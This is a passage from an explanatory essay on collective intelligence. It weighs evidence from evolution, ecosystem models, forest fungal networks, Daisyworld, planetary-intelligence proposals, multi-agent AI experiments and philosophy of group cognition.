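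Marc Harper, in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), and Cosma Shalizi, in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), independently noticed the match between Bayesian updating and the replicator equation. The match is exact, but it proves little about evolution. Shalizi showed that Bayesian updating follows the equation, not that everything that follows the equation is reasoning. As Iacovacci (2026) points out in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, the equation describes anything that grows in proportion to its size, once the amounts are converted into shares. Money in two savings accounts with different interest rates obeys it too, and nobody thinks the accounts are learning which rate is better. The biologist Steven Frank, in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012),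 called the analogy "little more than a match of labels".

The match also covers selection but not mutation. Selection in this equation can only change the shares of types that already exist, just as Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. New types come from mutation, and Iacovacci cites a result from *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017), by Ömer Deniz Akyıldız, that the equation is no longer a Bayesian update once mutation is added.

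Iacovacci prefers to see each mutation as a small experiment. When a microbe produces a mutant offspring, the parent is the control, and the difference in fitness between them measures the mutation's effect. Selection then keeps the changes that do no harm. His account holds for asexual organisms in a constant environment, where mutations arise whether or not they help. It includes no mechanism that would make later mutations more likely to help than earlier ones.

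### Can evolution learn to produce better variants?

In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) make the stronger claim that evolution can get better at producing useful variation. Learning theory explains how a system that makes small corrections can use past experience to act well in future. They argue that the same theory applies to evolving populations.

The argument depends on genes influencing one another, so that a mutation's effect on the body depends on how the genes are linked. For example, an animal's best leg length might change from century to century, while its left and right legs must always match. At first, most mutations change the length of only one leg and are useless. Then a link arises between the genes for the two legs, so that a single mutation changes both. After that, random mutations mostly produce animals with matching legs, including lengths that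 no ancestor had. The population has in effect generalised from its past, as an artificial neural network trained on photographs of cats can recognise a cat it was never shown.

Selection can produce genetic links that are useful in new environments without foresight, as long as those environments share some regularity with the old ones. A neural network likewise learns without seeing its future examples. Each genetic link spreads because it helps in the current environment. A link that helps in only one environment tends to disappear in the next, while one that helps in all of them stays.

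Simulations support this. In 2014 Watson and other colleagues evolved artificial gene networks towards several target body patterns in turn, and found that the networks could later reproduce a whole pattern from a partial start. Kostas Kouvaris, Watson and others reported in 2017 that such networks could also fail as machine-learning systems can, by fitting past targets too closely to cope with new ones. Noisy environments and a penalty for complicated networks helped the simulated populations to generalise, as similar measures do in machine learning. The University of Southampton's *Is evolution more intelligent than we thought?* (2016), reporting Watson's view, states that research shows evolution can learn from experience. That goes beyond these results, because the simulated populations were small programs and the programmers chose the regularities for them to find.

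The best evidence from living organisms is a 2025 experiment by Michael Barnett, Lena Meister and Paul Rainey on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Lineages had to switch repeatedly between producing cellulose and not producing it, each time by mutation. When a lineage failed to switch in time, the researchers replaced it with a copy of a successful one. Eventually some bacteria had a short stretch of DNA that mutated up to 10,000 times as often as usual, which let them switch quickly whenever conditions changed. So a living population can become better at producing the variants it needs. But these bacteria only switched between two states their ancestors had already been in, which is closer to memory than to generalisation. The experimenters had also arranged for whole lineages to compete.

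Evolution does worse on the goal test. Distantly related animals have evolved similar eyes and wings by different routes, but a population has no fixed outcome that it returns to. James's frog swam down to get out, but selection by itself does not take such detours. If a population could reach a much better design only through several worse ones, selection would remove the worse ones as they appeared. A population can still reach the better design by luck, particularly if it is small, because chance matters more in small populations.

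### Ecosystems that return to past states

Watson and Szathmáry also worked on a model that applies the idea to ecosystems, described in *What can ecosystems learn?* (Power et al., 2015). It starts from an old observation that the equations for competing species resemble those for connected neurons. The density of a species corresponds to a neuron's activity, and the effect of one species on another corresponds to a connection between neurons. The model adds a way for these connections to change.

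Suppose that a mutation lets members of one species avoid some of the competition from another, perhaps by feeding at a different time of day. The rate at which such improvements accumulate is

$$v_{ij} = \frac{m_i}{k_i}\, g\, \mu\, x_i x_j$$

- $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the densities of the species that improves and of its competitor.
- $m_i$ is the growth rate of species $i$, and $k_i$ is the density it would reach without competitors.
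- $g$ is how much a typical helpful mutation reduces the competition.
- $\mu$ (mu) is the rate at which such mutations arise.

Both densities matter because a more numerous species has more mutants, and avoiding a competitor helps more when that competitor is common. If two species both have a density of 10, the product is 100. If one falls to 1, the product is 10 and the link changes a tenth as fast. Hebb's rule, a standard model of learning in the brain, has the same form. The connection between two neurons strengthens in proportion to the product of their activities, which neuroscientists summarise as "neurons that fire together wire together".

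A species cannot escape all competition, so in the model, reducing competition with one species increases it with others. Species that thrive in the same conditions come to compete less with one another and more with species that thrive in different conditions.

Power and colleagues simulated 400 species in a climate that switched repeatedly between hot and cold, each favouring a different set of species. Before the links between species had evolved, the community followed the climate. Afterwards, it settled into either the hot or the cold community from any random start, even in a neutral climate. A few species typical of one community were enough to bring back the rest, and a badly scrambled community recovered. When started from a 55:45 mixture of the two, the community settled into the nearer one.

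The same memory made the community less responsive. As the simulated climate shifted slowly from hot to cold, the community kept its hot-climate state well past the midpoint, then changed suddenly. In very long runs, the links grew so strong that the community stayed in one state whatever the climate.

These results all come from a model. Power and colleagues mention that it might explain why Bali and Lombok have distinct birds, even though the strait between the islands is narrow enough to fly across. Other ecologists had suggested that the birds on each island evolved together into a community that resists newcomers, but the model does not test that. It also leaves out species that eat or help one another. The simulations assume that any two species harm each other equally, and both reviewers of the paper objected to this. One of them, Rob Knight, gave the example of a microbe that makes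 an antibiotic against a rival with no defence. The team replied that their equation for the links does not need this assumption, although the simulations do.

*Training Ecosystems* (2026), a more recent set of simulations, tested for habituation and sensitisation. It leaves open whether evolution exploits such effects in real ecosystems, and suggests looking for them in bacteria and the viruses that infect them, which reproduce quickly and can be kept in a laboratory. A good experiment would alternate the conditions of a microbial community for many generations, remove half of its species, and test whether it returned to an earlier state more reliably than a community without that history.

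### Can an ecosystem adapt if nothing selects it?

Natural selection can shape foxes because cubs inherit their parents' traits and some foxes leave more cubs than others. Ecosystems do not usually reproduce in this way, so most biologists doubt that natural selection could organise one for its own benefit. Experimenters can breed ecosystems, however. In 2000 William Swenson, David Sloan Wilson and Roberta Elias grew plants in pots of soil, then started each new round with soil from the pots with the largest plants in one line and the smallest in another. The lines came to differ in plant size, which shows that ecosystems can respond to deliberate breeding but not that natural selection acts on them this way in the wild.

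Power and colleagues accept that ecosystems are not normally units of selection and argue that they need not be. In their model, selection acts only on individuals, much as a network of neurons can form memories by a local rule, without any signal of how well the whole network is doing.

The reply answers the objection for memory but not for intelligence. A network that learns without such a signal stores whatever happened often, whether or not it was good. A community might store a state in which most of its species barely survive, and return to it as reliably as to a better one. To pass the learning test, it would have to get better at something, and nobody has said what that would be for an ecosystem. Power and colleagues point to other work in which similar networks became better at solving problems as their memories formed, but leave open whether ecosystems do the same.

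The model does better on the criterion of ownership, which requires any intelligence to belong to the collective itself. Watson and Levin (2023), in *The collective intelligence of evolution and development*, argue that this is so only if the intelligence comes from the relationships between the members and not from their cleverness. The simulated community meets this condition because its memory is in the links between species, and no species carries a record of the whole.

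### Do trees share resources through fungi?

Fungi can also physically link trees in a forest. Mycorrhizal fungi live on tree roots, supplying the tree with nutrients and receiving sugar in return. Their threads spread through the soil and can reach the roots of several trees.

In 1997 Suzanne Simard and colleagues tested whether carbon moves between trees in this way. In a Canadian forest, they gave birch and Douglas fir seedlings carbon dioxide labelled with different isotopes and later found carbon from each species in the other. On balance the firs gained carbon, equal on average to 6% of the labelled carbon they took in through photosynthesis, and the gain depended on how shaded they were. Cedar seedlings, which use a different kind of fungus and could not have joined the network, picked up only about 18% as much. The team concluded that most of the carbon had travelled through fungi.

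A laboratory experiment that Simard's team published the same year had less clear results. The researchers cut the fungal threads between birch and fir in some containers just before labelling, but this did not significantly change how much carbon moved. Carbon can also pass from one root to another through the soil.

Popular accounts went much further, describing forests in which old "mother trees" feed their offspring and warn their neighbours of danger. Simard's memoir *Finding the Mother Tree* (2021) gave these ideas a large audience. In 2023 Justine Karst, Melanie Jones (a co-author of the 1997 field study) and Jason Hoeksema reviewed the evidence in *Nature Ecology & Evolution*. They judged that field studies were too few, too varied and too open to other explanations to show that fungal networks are widespread in forests, or that seedlings grow better because of what they receive through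 these networks. They found no peer-reviewed evidence that mature trees preferentially send resources or warnings to their offspring through fungi. They also reported that unsupported statements about the networks in scientific papers had doubled in 25 years.

Simard, Ryan and Perry (2025) reply in *Response to questions about common mycorrhizal networks* that the review's selection of 18 studies was subjective and omitted research on seedlings that establish themselves near older trees. They also object that counting each year of a paper's record separately inflated the review's citation analysis to 273 data points. They argue that carbon travels through soil and fungi at the same time, and that the cedars were too healthy for poorer roots to explain why they received so little carbon. They accept that nobody has established how trees recognise their relatives below ground.

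The complaint about citations does not affect the review's biological conclusions. The cedar comparison suggests that fungi matter, but birch and cedar also differ in other ways, and cutting the threads, a more direct test, did not confirm this. Better evidence that trees exchange carbon came later. *Belowground carbon trade among tall trees in a temperate forest* reports that labelled carbon from 40-metre spruces reached neighbouring beeches, larches and pines, at a rate of about 280 kilograms per hectare a year. But the carbon moved in both directions between species, which does not show that any tree was looking after another.

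Even proof that the network exists would not show that a forest is intelligent. Carbon could flow from trees with plenty to trees with little, as water runs through a pipe from a full tank to an empty one, and the effect of shade on the 1997 transfer fits this explanation. To apply the goal test, researchers would have to cut a struggling seedling's links and see whether the forest supplied it by another route, then check whether the supply fell once the seedling had recovered.

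### Daisyworld

In the 1970s the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that living things help keep the Earth habitable by regulating conditions such as temperature. Critics thought the hypothesis implied that the planet had a purpose, and objected that natural selection could not have produced such regulation, since planets do not compete or reproduce. In 1983 Andrew Watson and Lovelock answered with Daisyworld, a model in which regulation needs no purpose.

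Daisyworld is an imaginary planet that orbits a slowly brightening sun. Only two kinds of daisy grow there. White daisies reflect 75% of the sunlight that hits them, black ones 25% and bare ground 50%, so a patch of black daisies is 10 degrees warmer than a patch of white ones. Both kinds grow at the rate

$$\beta = 1 - 0.003265\,(22.5 - T)^2$$

- $\beta$ (beta) is the growth rate, which is highest at 22.5°C and falls to zero at 5°C and 40°C.
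- $T$ is the local temperature in degrees Celsius.

Growth also slows as bare ground runs out, and daisies die at a constant rate of 0.3. When the sun is weak, black daisies spread because they warm their own patch. As they cover more ground, the whole planet absorbs more heat. When the sun is strong, white daisies have the advantage because they stay cool, and as they spread they cool the planet too. Solving the model for four levels of sunlight gives these results:

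| Sunlight | Temperature without daisies | Temperature with daisies | Ground under black daisies | Ground under white daisies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11°C | 25°C | 55% | 12% |
| 100% | 27°C | 22°C | 27% | 40% |
| 120% | 41°C | 20°C | 10% | 58% |
| 140% | 53°C | 21°C | none | 69% |

The temperature hardly changes while the sunlight rises by three-quarters, and between the first row and the third the planet even cools as its sun brightens. No daisy has any information about the planet. The daisies regulate the temperature because whatever helps a daisy locally also pushes the global temperature towards what daisies need. At about 156% sunlight even white daisies get too hot and die out. The temperature then jumps to about 62°C, and the daisies could not grow back until the sunlight fell to about 120%.

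Watson and Lovelock showed that life could regulate a planet's temperature without foresight, which critics of Gaia had doubted. They did not show that life must do so. They assumed that each kind of daisy changes local and global temperature in the same direction, and that both kinds always grow best at 22.5°C. When Robertson and Robinson let that optimum evolve in *Darwinian Daisyworld* (1998), regulation broke down because the daisies adapted to the temperature instead of changing it.

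Daisyworld is also more like a thermostat than like James's frog. It holds one temperature, and only by changing the balance between black and white daisies. If somebody removed the white daisies at 120% sunlight, the black ones would die of heat, and the planet would warm from 20°C to 41°C because it has no other way to cool down. Daisyworld does not learn either, since a second spell of brightening would have the same effect as the first.

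The real Earth has some stabilising feedbacks. In a warmer climate, rocks weather faster, which removes more carbon dioxide from the air and cools the planet. Plants and microbes speed up this weathering, but it would also happen on a lifeless planet. Life has also caused upheavals, as when cyanobacteria began to fill the air with oxygen about 2.5 billion years ago and changed the planet's chemistry. One proposal for how stable feedbacks could arise without competition between planets is that unstable arrangements keep collapsing until one happens to last.

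### Planetary intelligence

Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, ask whether a planet could be intelligent as well as self-regulating. The astrophysicist Adam Frank (not the biologist Steven Frank) and his co-authors define planetary intelligence as collective knowledge that operates at the scale of a planet and forms part of how its systems work. They suggest that such a planet would have five properties:

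- behaviour that appears only at the scale of the whole;
- networks that carry information;
- information that means something to the system that uses it;
- semi-independent parts whose joint patterns influence each part in turn;
- self-maintenance, so that the system keeps producing the conditions it depends on.

Oxygen illustrates the third property. Organisms on Earth respond to changes in its level, and their responses alter the level again. On a lifeless planet, the level may also rise and fall, but nothing uses the change as a signal. Frank and colleagues conjecture that the feedback on Earth could amount to a kind of knowing. They also suggest that fungal networks under forests may carry such information, but this is weak support because what those networks carry is disputed.

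They place today's Earth in a middle stage, with less planetary intelligence than it had before people built global industry. Human technology has vast information networks but is undermining the climate it depends on, so it lacks self-maintenance. Their most promising example is the international response to the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which they call nascent because individuals and governments made the decisions. In line with the ownership test, they add that a benevolent dictator who managed the planet well would not count as planetary intelligence, because the control would be local.

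The physicist Charles Lineweaver doubts that anyone could measure planetary intelligence. In *Planetary Intelligence* (2022), he asks whether jungles are more intelligent than savannahs, and whether an atmosphere with oxygen is smarter than one without. He points out that if intelligent planets were common and lasted for billions of years, astronomers might expect to have seen signs of them by now. He calls the proposal a useful fiction that might inspire people to look after the biosphere. Frank and his co-authors themselves describe it as a thought experiment, according to the University of Rochester.

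Their framework describes organisation well, but none of the five properties requires a planet to solve a problem. A planet could have all five and still respond to every disturbance in the same way, as Daisyworld does. The ozone case comes closer, because people noticed a threat, worked out its cause and changed what industry produced. That would count as intelligence by most definitions, but it belongs to the scientists, negotiators and institutions that did the work. They were able to act on a planetary scale without the Earth itself being intelligent.

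| Case | Goal test | Learning test | Generality test | Gain test | Ownership test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | no fixed goal, and detours only by luck | yes in simulations, and partly in bacteria | wide, though slow | hard to apply, since no member attempts the same task | yes |
| Ecosystems in the 2015 model | return to past states | memory, but no measure of performance | weak | yes, since no species can restore a community alone | yes |
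| Trees that share fungi | not tested | not tested | not tested | disputed | unclear |
| Daisyworld | one goal, one means | no | no | yes | partly, since the modellers set the preferred temperature |
| Earth with people | in cases such as ozone | yes, through people | yes, through people | yes | belongs to people and their institutions |

Daisyworld's success on the gain test shows that the test by itself is easy to pass. White daisies alone would be too cold to start growing at 80% sunlight, and black daisies alone could not survive at 120%. Together they keep the planet comfortable at both levels, but a heater and an air conditioner can do the same for a room in cold and hot weather.

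## Are teams of AI agents more intelligent than their members?

The gain test is more informative when each member could attempt the whole task alone, as a person can but a daisy cannot. Groups of people are still hard to compare fairly with individuals, because people get tired, remember earlier trials and can't be copied. AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task step by step, avoid these problems. An experimenter can run five copies of one agent, switch their communication on or off, and give a single copy as much computation as the whole team uses.

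### A society inside one model

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*, expect the next leap in intelligence to come from billions of people working with many more AI agents. They argue that earlier leaps came from new kinds of social organisation. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, so they consider the system more intelligent than he was. They call the usual idea of an intelligence explosion, in which one machine improves itself until it far surpasses people, almost certainly wrong. They think that policies against a single superintelligence may be aimed at something that will never exist.

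The scribe's ignorance shows that knowledge was divided, as it was on the *Palau*, but not that the accounting system could solve problems. For AI, the essay relies mainly on *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. The study is about reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models built on the same base models. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for signs of conversation in the models' reasoning. After controlling for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain questions followed by answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 interrupted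 its reasoning with "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene", while the ordinary model went straight on to a wrong answer.

To check the judge, the researchers gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. But every debate had at least two speakers, so this does not show that the judge can recognise one person thinking aloud.

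The researchers also amplified an internal feature of a small version of DeepSeek-R1 while the model played Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. (With 25, 30, 3 and 4, one way to make 32 is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) The feature tends to be active on words such as "Oh!" in conversation. Amplifying it raised accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

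This is good evidence that the feature matters, but the model also checked its work far more often when the feature was stronger. Amplifying a random conversational feature raised accuracy by only about 4 points more than amplifying a random unrelated one, so much of the larger gain may come from rechecking, not from conversation in general. In a separate experiment, models rewarded only for correct answers began to question themselves without any training in dialogue, which suggests the habit is useful. Still, a single network wrote every line. If that counts as a society, so does a person arguing with herself on paper, and "intelligence is social" becomes a description of careful thinking instead of a finding about groups.

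### Collective stupidity

The network scientist Petter Holme replied in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, that groups can produce stupidity as well as intelligence. He points to the diminishing returns on academic research. If the two effects now roughly balance, he suggests, agents that learned from human knowledge may get no further than people have. He admits that his argument also relies on an analogy with human society, which he thinks both sides should give up.

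Simulated markets provide some direct evidence of collective failure. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), five firms run by AI agents sold the same product for 365 simulated days, and the agents failed to keep competition from bankrupting firms. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that prices settled less well among AI agents than among people in double auctions like those Vernon Smith ran in his classroom.

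The largest test so far took place on MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted tasks there from accounts that looked like ordinary agents' accounts and waited for replies.

| Task | Posts | Share with no reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | 0.14% of discussions reached the right answer |
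| School arithmetic, with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 12 attempts were correct |
| Continuing a count from the last number | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies were correct |

Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% of the exam questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. Almost all of the gap between the discussions and the models working alone comes from questions that drew no comments. On the 35 questions that drew comments, the discussions reached three right answers, four questions had at least one correct comment, and the two models alone got five and seven right. Those differences are too small to mean much.

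A huge population of agents does not become intelligent just by sharing a website. The MoltBook experiment is much weaker evidence about what agents can do when they have a reason to cooperate, because no agent there had to reply. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that no AI society in the full sense exists yet, because one would need agents with their own objectives, shared rules, autonomy and sustained interaction on a large scale. MoltBook lacks sustained interaction, since its threads rarely go beyond a single round of replies.

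### Agents that go bankrupt

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, gave agents a reason to work together by making them pay for the right to act. All the agents run the same language model and differ only in their written instructions, which include when to offer to act. At each step, the eligible agent with the highest bid acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Whoever acts last collects the reward for the task. Suppose a planner bids 3, an executor 5 and a checker 6, and a correct answer earns 10:

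| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Executor | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Checker | 6 | 10 | 4 |

If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 6. Checkers that keep taking over bad work go bankrupt, and once no agent will take over from a careless executor, the executor loses its 5 as well. Gains and losses thus pass back through the chain without a manager to assign credit. Agents also pay rent. The system replaces bankrupt agents with corrected versions and makes variants of rich ones. Each newcomer bids slightly more than its rivals, so it gets at least one chance to act.

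On a set of competition mathematics problems, a team of agents restricted to short outputs averaged 43.9%, against 51.9% for the same model working alone. The headline result, a rise from 15.9% to 57.0%, was the team's best run. On questions about company finances, a team whose agents could each use only one of four tools averaged 52.5%, against 45.0% for a single agent with all four. On a chip-design task, the team's results were about 9% better than a lone agent's.

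The system does pass the learning test. The underlying model never changed, yet the population improved as its instructions changed and money moved between agents, much as wealth moves towards better forecasters in a betting market. Removing the auctions lowered the average score on the finance questions from 52.5% to 48.0%. Without corrected replacements for bankrupt agents, the score fell to 26.0%, so the economy seems to help mainly by weeding out and rewriting bad instructions.

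### Equal computing budgets

Many studies compare a team with one quick attempt by one agent, so a better team score might come from extra computing rather than teamwork. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the team's score by the best score a single agent can reach with the same resources. Only a ratio above 1 counts as a gain from collaboration.

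The resources are usually tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many separate answers a debate costs:

$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

- $k$ is the number of separate answers that would use as many tokens as the debate.
- $K$ is the number of agents.
- $T$ is the number of rounds.
- $r$ is the share of an answer's tokens that the agent writes, the rest being the question and instructions it reads.

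The first term counts the answers the agents write, and the second accounts for reading one another's answers. With five agents, three rounds and $r = 0.2$, the total is equivalent to 15 + 8 = 23 answers. A fair comparison is therefore with one agent that answers 23 times and submits its most common answer.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed nine published studies on this basis. In one of them, single answers were right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. But a vote on the five answers the agents gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time and took less computation than the debate.

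Across 474 comparisons in which the single agent also got several attempts or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average and failed to beat the single agent in 74% of cases. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures probably make teams look worse than a random sample would. The average gap was only 1.2 points when studies enforced a matched budget or a shared limit.

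The paper then reports its own experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The first two rows below come from that experiment, and the third from *EvoMAS* (2026), a system that evolves the design of its teams.

| Task | Separate attempts | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions that every agent sees in full | 58.1% (13,982 tokens) | 56.7% (19,571 tokens) |
| Choosing among four candidates, with the evidence split between five agents | 1.0% (23,002 tokens) | 18.2% (23,604 tokens) |
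| Repairing faults in real software | 37.8% (40 million tokens) | 42.7% (29 million tokens) |

The difference on the exam questions is within the margin of error, but the debaters were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of them, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers. Agreement after a discussion is therefore a poor sign that a team is right. In theory, debate should also add little here, because if every agent starts with the same information, their messages cannot contain anything about the answer that an ideal reader could not have worked out from that information. Real models are not ideal readers, so a debate can still help by making them compute more, but so can thinking for longer.

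In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking*, Tran and Kiela (2026) make a similar argument about questions that require linking several facts. Single agents matched or beat teams when both had the same number of thinking tokens. Their theory predicts that teams catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long text, since dividing the reading should then help.

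When the evidence was split, so that agents had something to tell each other, the debate easily beat separate votes but still did worse than picking a candidate at random, which would be right 25% of the time. Each agent saw four facts that favoured a wrong candidate and only two of the six that favoured the right one. All five agents mentioned all of their private facts in only 6% of cases. A single agent with all the evidence did far better than the team, choosing correctly 92.5% of the time and using 777 tokens. Larger models may share information better.

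Teams have their clearest advantage in software repair, where *EvoMAS* did better than ten separate attempts while using fewer tokens. But a centrally managed team did better in only five of 18 comparisons on software and command-line work from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). The team's design therefore seems to matter as well as the task.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi concludes that communication can help when agents hold different information, when an outside check such as a program's tests can reject bad changes, or when different models make different mistakes. The first two conditions resemble those under which human groups beat their best member. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) rely on the third in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*. They argue that diverse teams search more widely and avoid settling too early on a wrong idea, as most doctors did when they blamed stomach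 acid for ulcers that bacteria cause. This has little experimental support in AI so far. Mixing two small models made their errors less alike but improved their vote by only 0.3 points.

Even when agents don't communicate, whether several outperform one on the same computing budget depends partly on how much each improves with more computing. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) assumes that an agent's edge over guessing grows as a power $\beta$ (beta) of the computing it receives. Suppose four agents split a budget equally and vote, with a coin toss to settle ties. If their errors are independent and their edges are small, the majority has about 1.5 times the edge of one member. A single agent with the whole budget has $4^\beta$ times that member's edge. This is 1.3 times when $\beta$ is 0.2, so the team does better, but 2.6 times when $\beta$ is 0.7, so the single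 agent does better. Copies of one model tend to share mistakes, which favours the single agent further.

### A theorem from a team of agents

Mathematics should suit teams because proofs are easier to check than to find. On 2 December 2026 Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Among whole numbers, 6 breaks into primes in only one way, as 2 × 3. In a number system that includes $\sqrt{-5}$, it also equals $(1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5})$. A structure called the class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails in such a system. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that one part of this group, the elements whose fifth power is the neutral element, has an average size of 2 across all systems built from the square root of a negative number. The same result for third powers was proved in 1971, but before DeepMind's proof nobody had shown even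 that the average for fifth powers was finite.

The team was Cogentic, a system of agents that all run on an internal version of Gemini 4. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how it works. A scheduler, which is not allowed to form its own mathematical opinions, splits the problem into several directions, and separate provers pursue them in parallel. Some reviewers look for errors in each draft, assuming every step is wrong, while others compare drafts to find shared blind spots. The system keeps any intermediate result that survives review, even from a rejected draft, and records dead ends so that later provers avoid them.

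Cogentic first showed that the average grows very slowly at most, then that it is finite, and finally that it is exactly 2. It also translated the main theorems into Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. The mathematician Carlo Pagano worked with the system, though accounts of his role differ in emphasis. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that Cogentic made its discoveries under his guidance. According to 新智元, he absorbed the main idea only after the proof was complete, then turned it into a general method, which the agents used to prove further results.

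The achievement shows that a team of agents can succeed at research where mathematicians had failed for decades, but not how much the team added, because neither account describes the same model working alone with the same amount of computing. Earlier cases also lack this comparison. Tandemly's *The model scored 19%. The system scored 48%* (2026) describes a DeepMind system that more than doubled Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on very hard mathematics problems, but the system also used more computing for its parallel work and repeated reviews.

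*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports a closer comparison. GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of an already proved conjecture in geometry, even with an expert's guidance, but a team of agents running the same model found one by itself in 20 hours. This suggests that organisation matters, although it is one case, chosen by a researcher presenting such systems, and the budgets may have differed. Running Gemini 4 many separate times, with the same budget and access to Lean, would show whether Cogentic's reviewers and shared records made the difference.

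Cogentic does better on the goal test, since it abandons routes that fail and tries others. The ownership test is harder to apply. Engineers wrote the rules for reviewing and record-keeping, but no prover or reviewer directs the others, and the records hold results that no single agent produced. Lee and colleagues would not call such a team a society, because its members have no objectives of their own. They regard the whole team as the smallest unit that acts independently, which makes it a better candidate for a single agent than a crowd like MoltBook.

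## Does the intelligence belong to the group or only to its members?

The ownership test excludes a group whose competence comes from one clever member. The philosopher Robert Rupert has a broader objection that applies even when every member contributes and nobody is in charge. He thinks that once we have described what the members think and how they affect one another, a group's thoughts would explain nothing more.

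### The redundancy argument

Rupert, in *Against Group Cognitive States*, asks whether groups literally have cognitive states, such as beliefs, intentions and memories. His argument has two premises:

1. If nobody can show that a group's cognitive states do distinctive explanatory work, and there is no independent reason to believe in them, we should tentatively conclude that they do not exist.
2. Nobody can show this, and there is no such reason.

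Rupert therefore tentatively concludes that groups have no cognitive states. His first premise is an application of Occam's razor. He supports the second with cases, such as one in which people say that Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system, and soon a woman named Sally has a job offer, an office key and a salary. Members of a hiring committee voted for her, somebody sent the letter and somebody else arranged the payments. Once we know what these people thought and did, attributing an intention to Microsoft itself explains nothing more. Rupert adds that the sentence about Microsoft may still be true, just as it can be true that the average American family has 3.14 members although no family does.

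He treats animal groups in the same way. A single great tit divides its visits between two feeding sites roughly in proportion to the food at each. If one site has 80% of the food and the other has 20%, about 80 of a hundred birds will be at the richer site at any moment. The birds' individual behavior is enough to explain this split, even though it looks like a clever collective solution.

Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the grammar of group action. "We lifted the piano" means that each of us contributed to one lifting, not that the group was a further agent who did the lifting. If it were, a duet would have three singers. The same goes for "we solved the crossword". Ludwig also imagines a problem so hard that one person spends a lifetime on it, a successor takes over, and a third person finishes it. None of them could have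 solved it alone, yet at any given time all the thinking was in one person's head.

One could resist the second premise by denying that members' thoughts are enough. Epstein (2022), in *Why group mental states are not exhaustively determined by member states*, argues that they usually are not. For example, a board's vote becomes a company's decision partly because of company law. But Rupert's explanation already includes the documents and other physical things that people use, so he can accept this point without adding a group mind.

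### Abilities that appear only in groups

The philosopher Robert Wilson, in *Group-level Cognizing, Collaborative Remembering, and Individuals*, describes an alternative to group minds that he calls the social manifestation thesis. On this view, individuals have some psychological properties that appear only when they belong to a certain kind of group. A person in a crowd may become angrier or less rational than she ever is alone, but the anger is still hers, even though the crowd brings it out.

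Wilson (2005) thinks, in *Collective memory, group minds, and the extended mind thesis*, that writers often slide from this claim to the much stronger one that the group has a mind. His example is the French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs, who wrote that a family can remember. But Halbwachs's discussion of families is mostly about how their traditions shape what each relative remembers, which doesn't require the family itself to have a memory.

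Wilson's thesis fits some of the evidence on human teams. When the philosopher Georg Theiner cited the c factor as support for group cognition, his colleague Bryce Huebner objected that an individualist would expect the same result, because people sensitive to one another work together better. The thesis fits ant colonies less well. A house-hunting ant inspects a nest and accepts or rejects it, much as she would alone, but only the colony shows the ability to choose well among eight nests.

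### Does organisation make a difference?

Theiner, Allen and Goldstone have defended group cognition by looking at particular abilities, such as memory and problem-solving, instead of at minds in general. In *Recognizing group cognition* (2010), they argue that some of a group's abilities depend on how it is organised and are more than the sum of its members' abilities.

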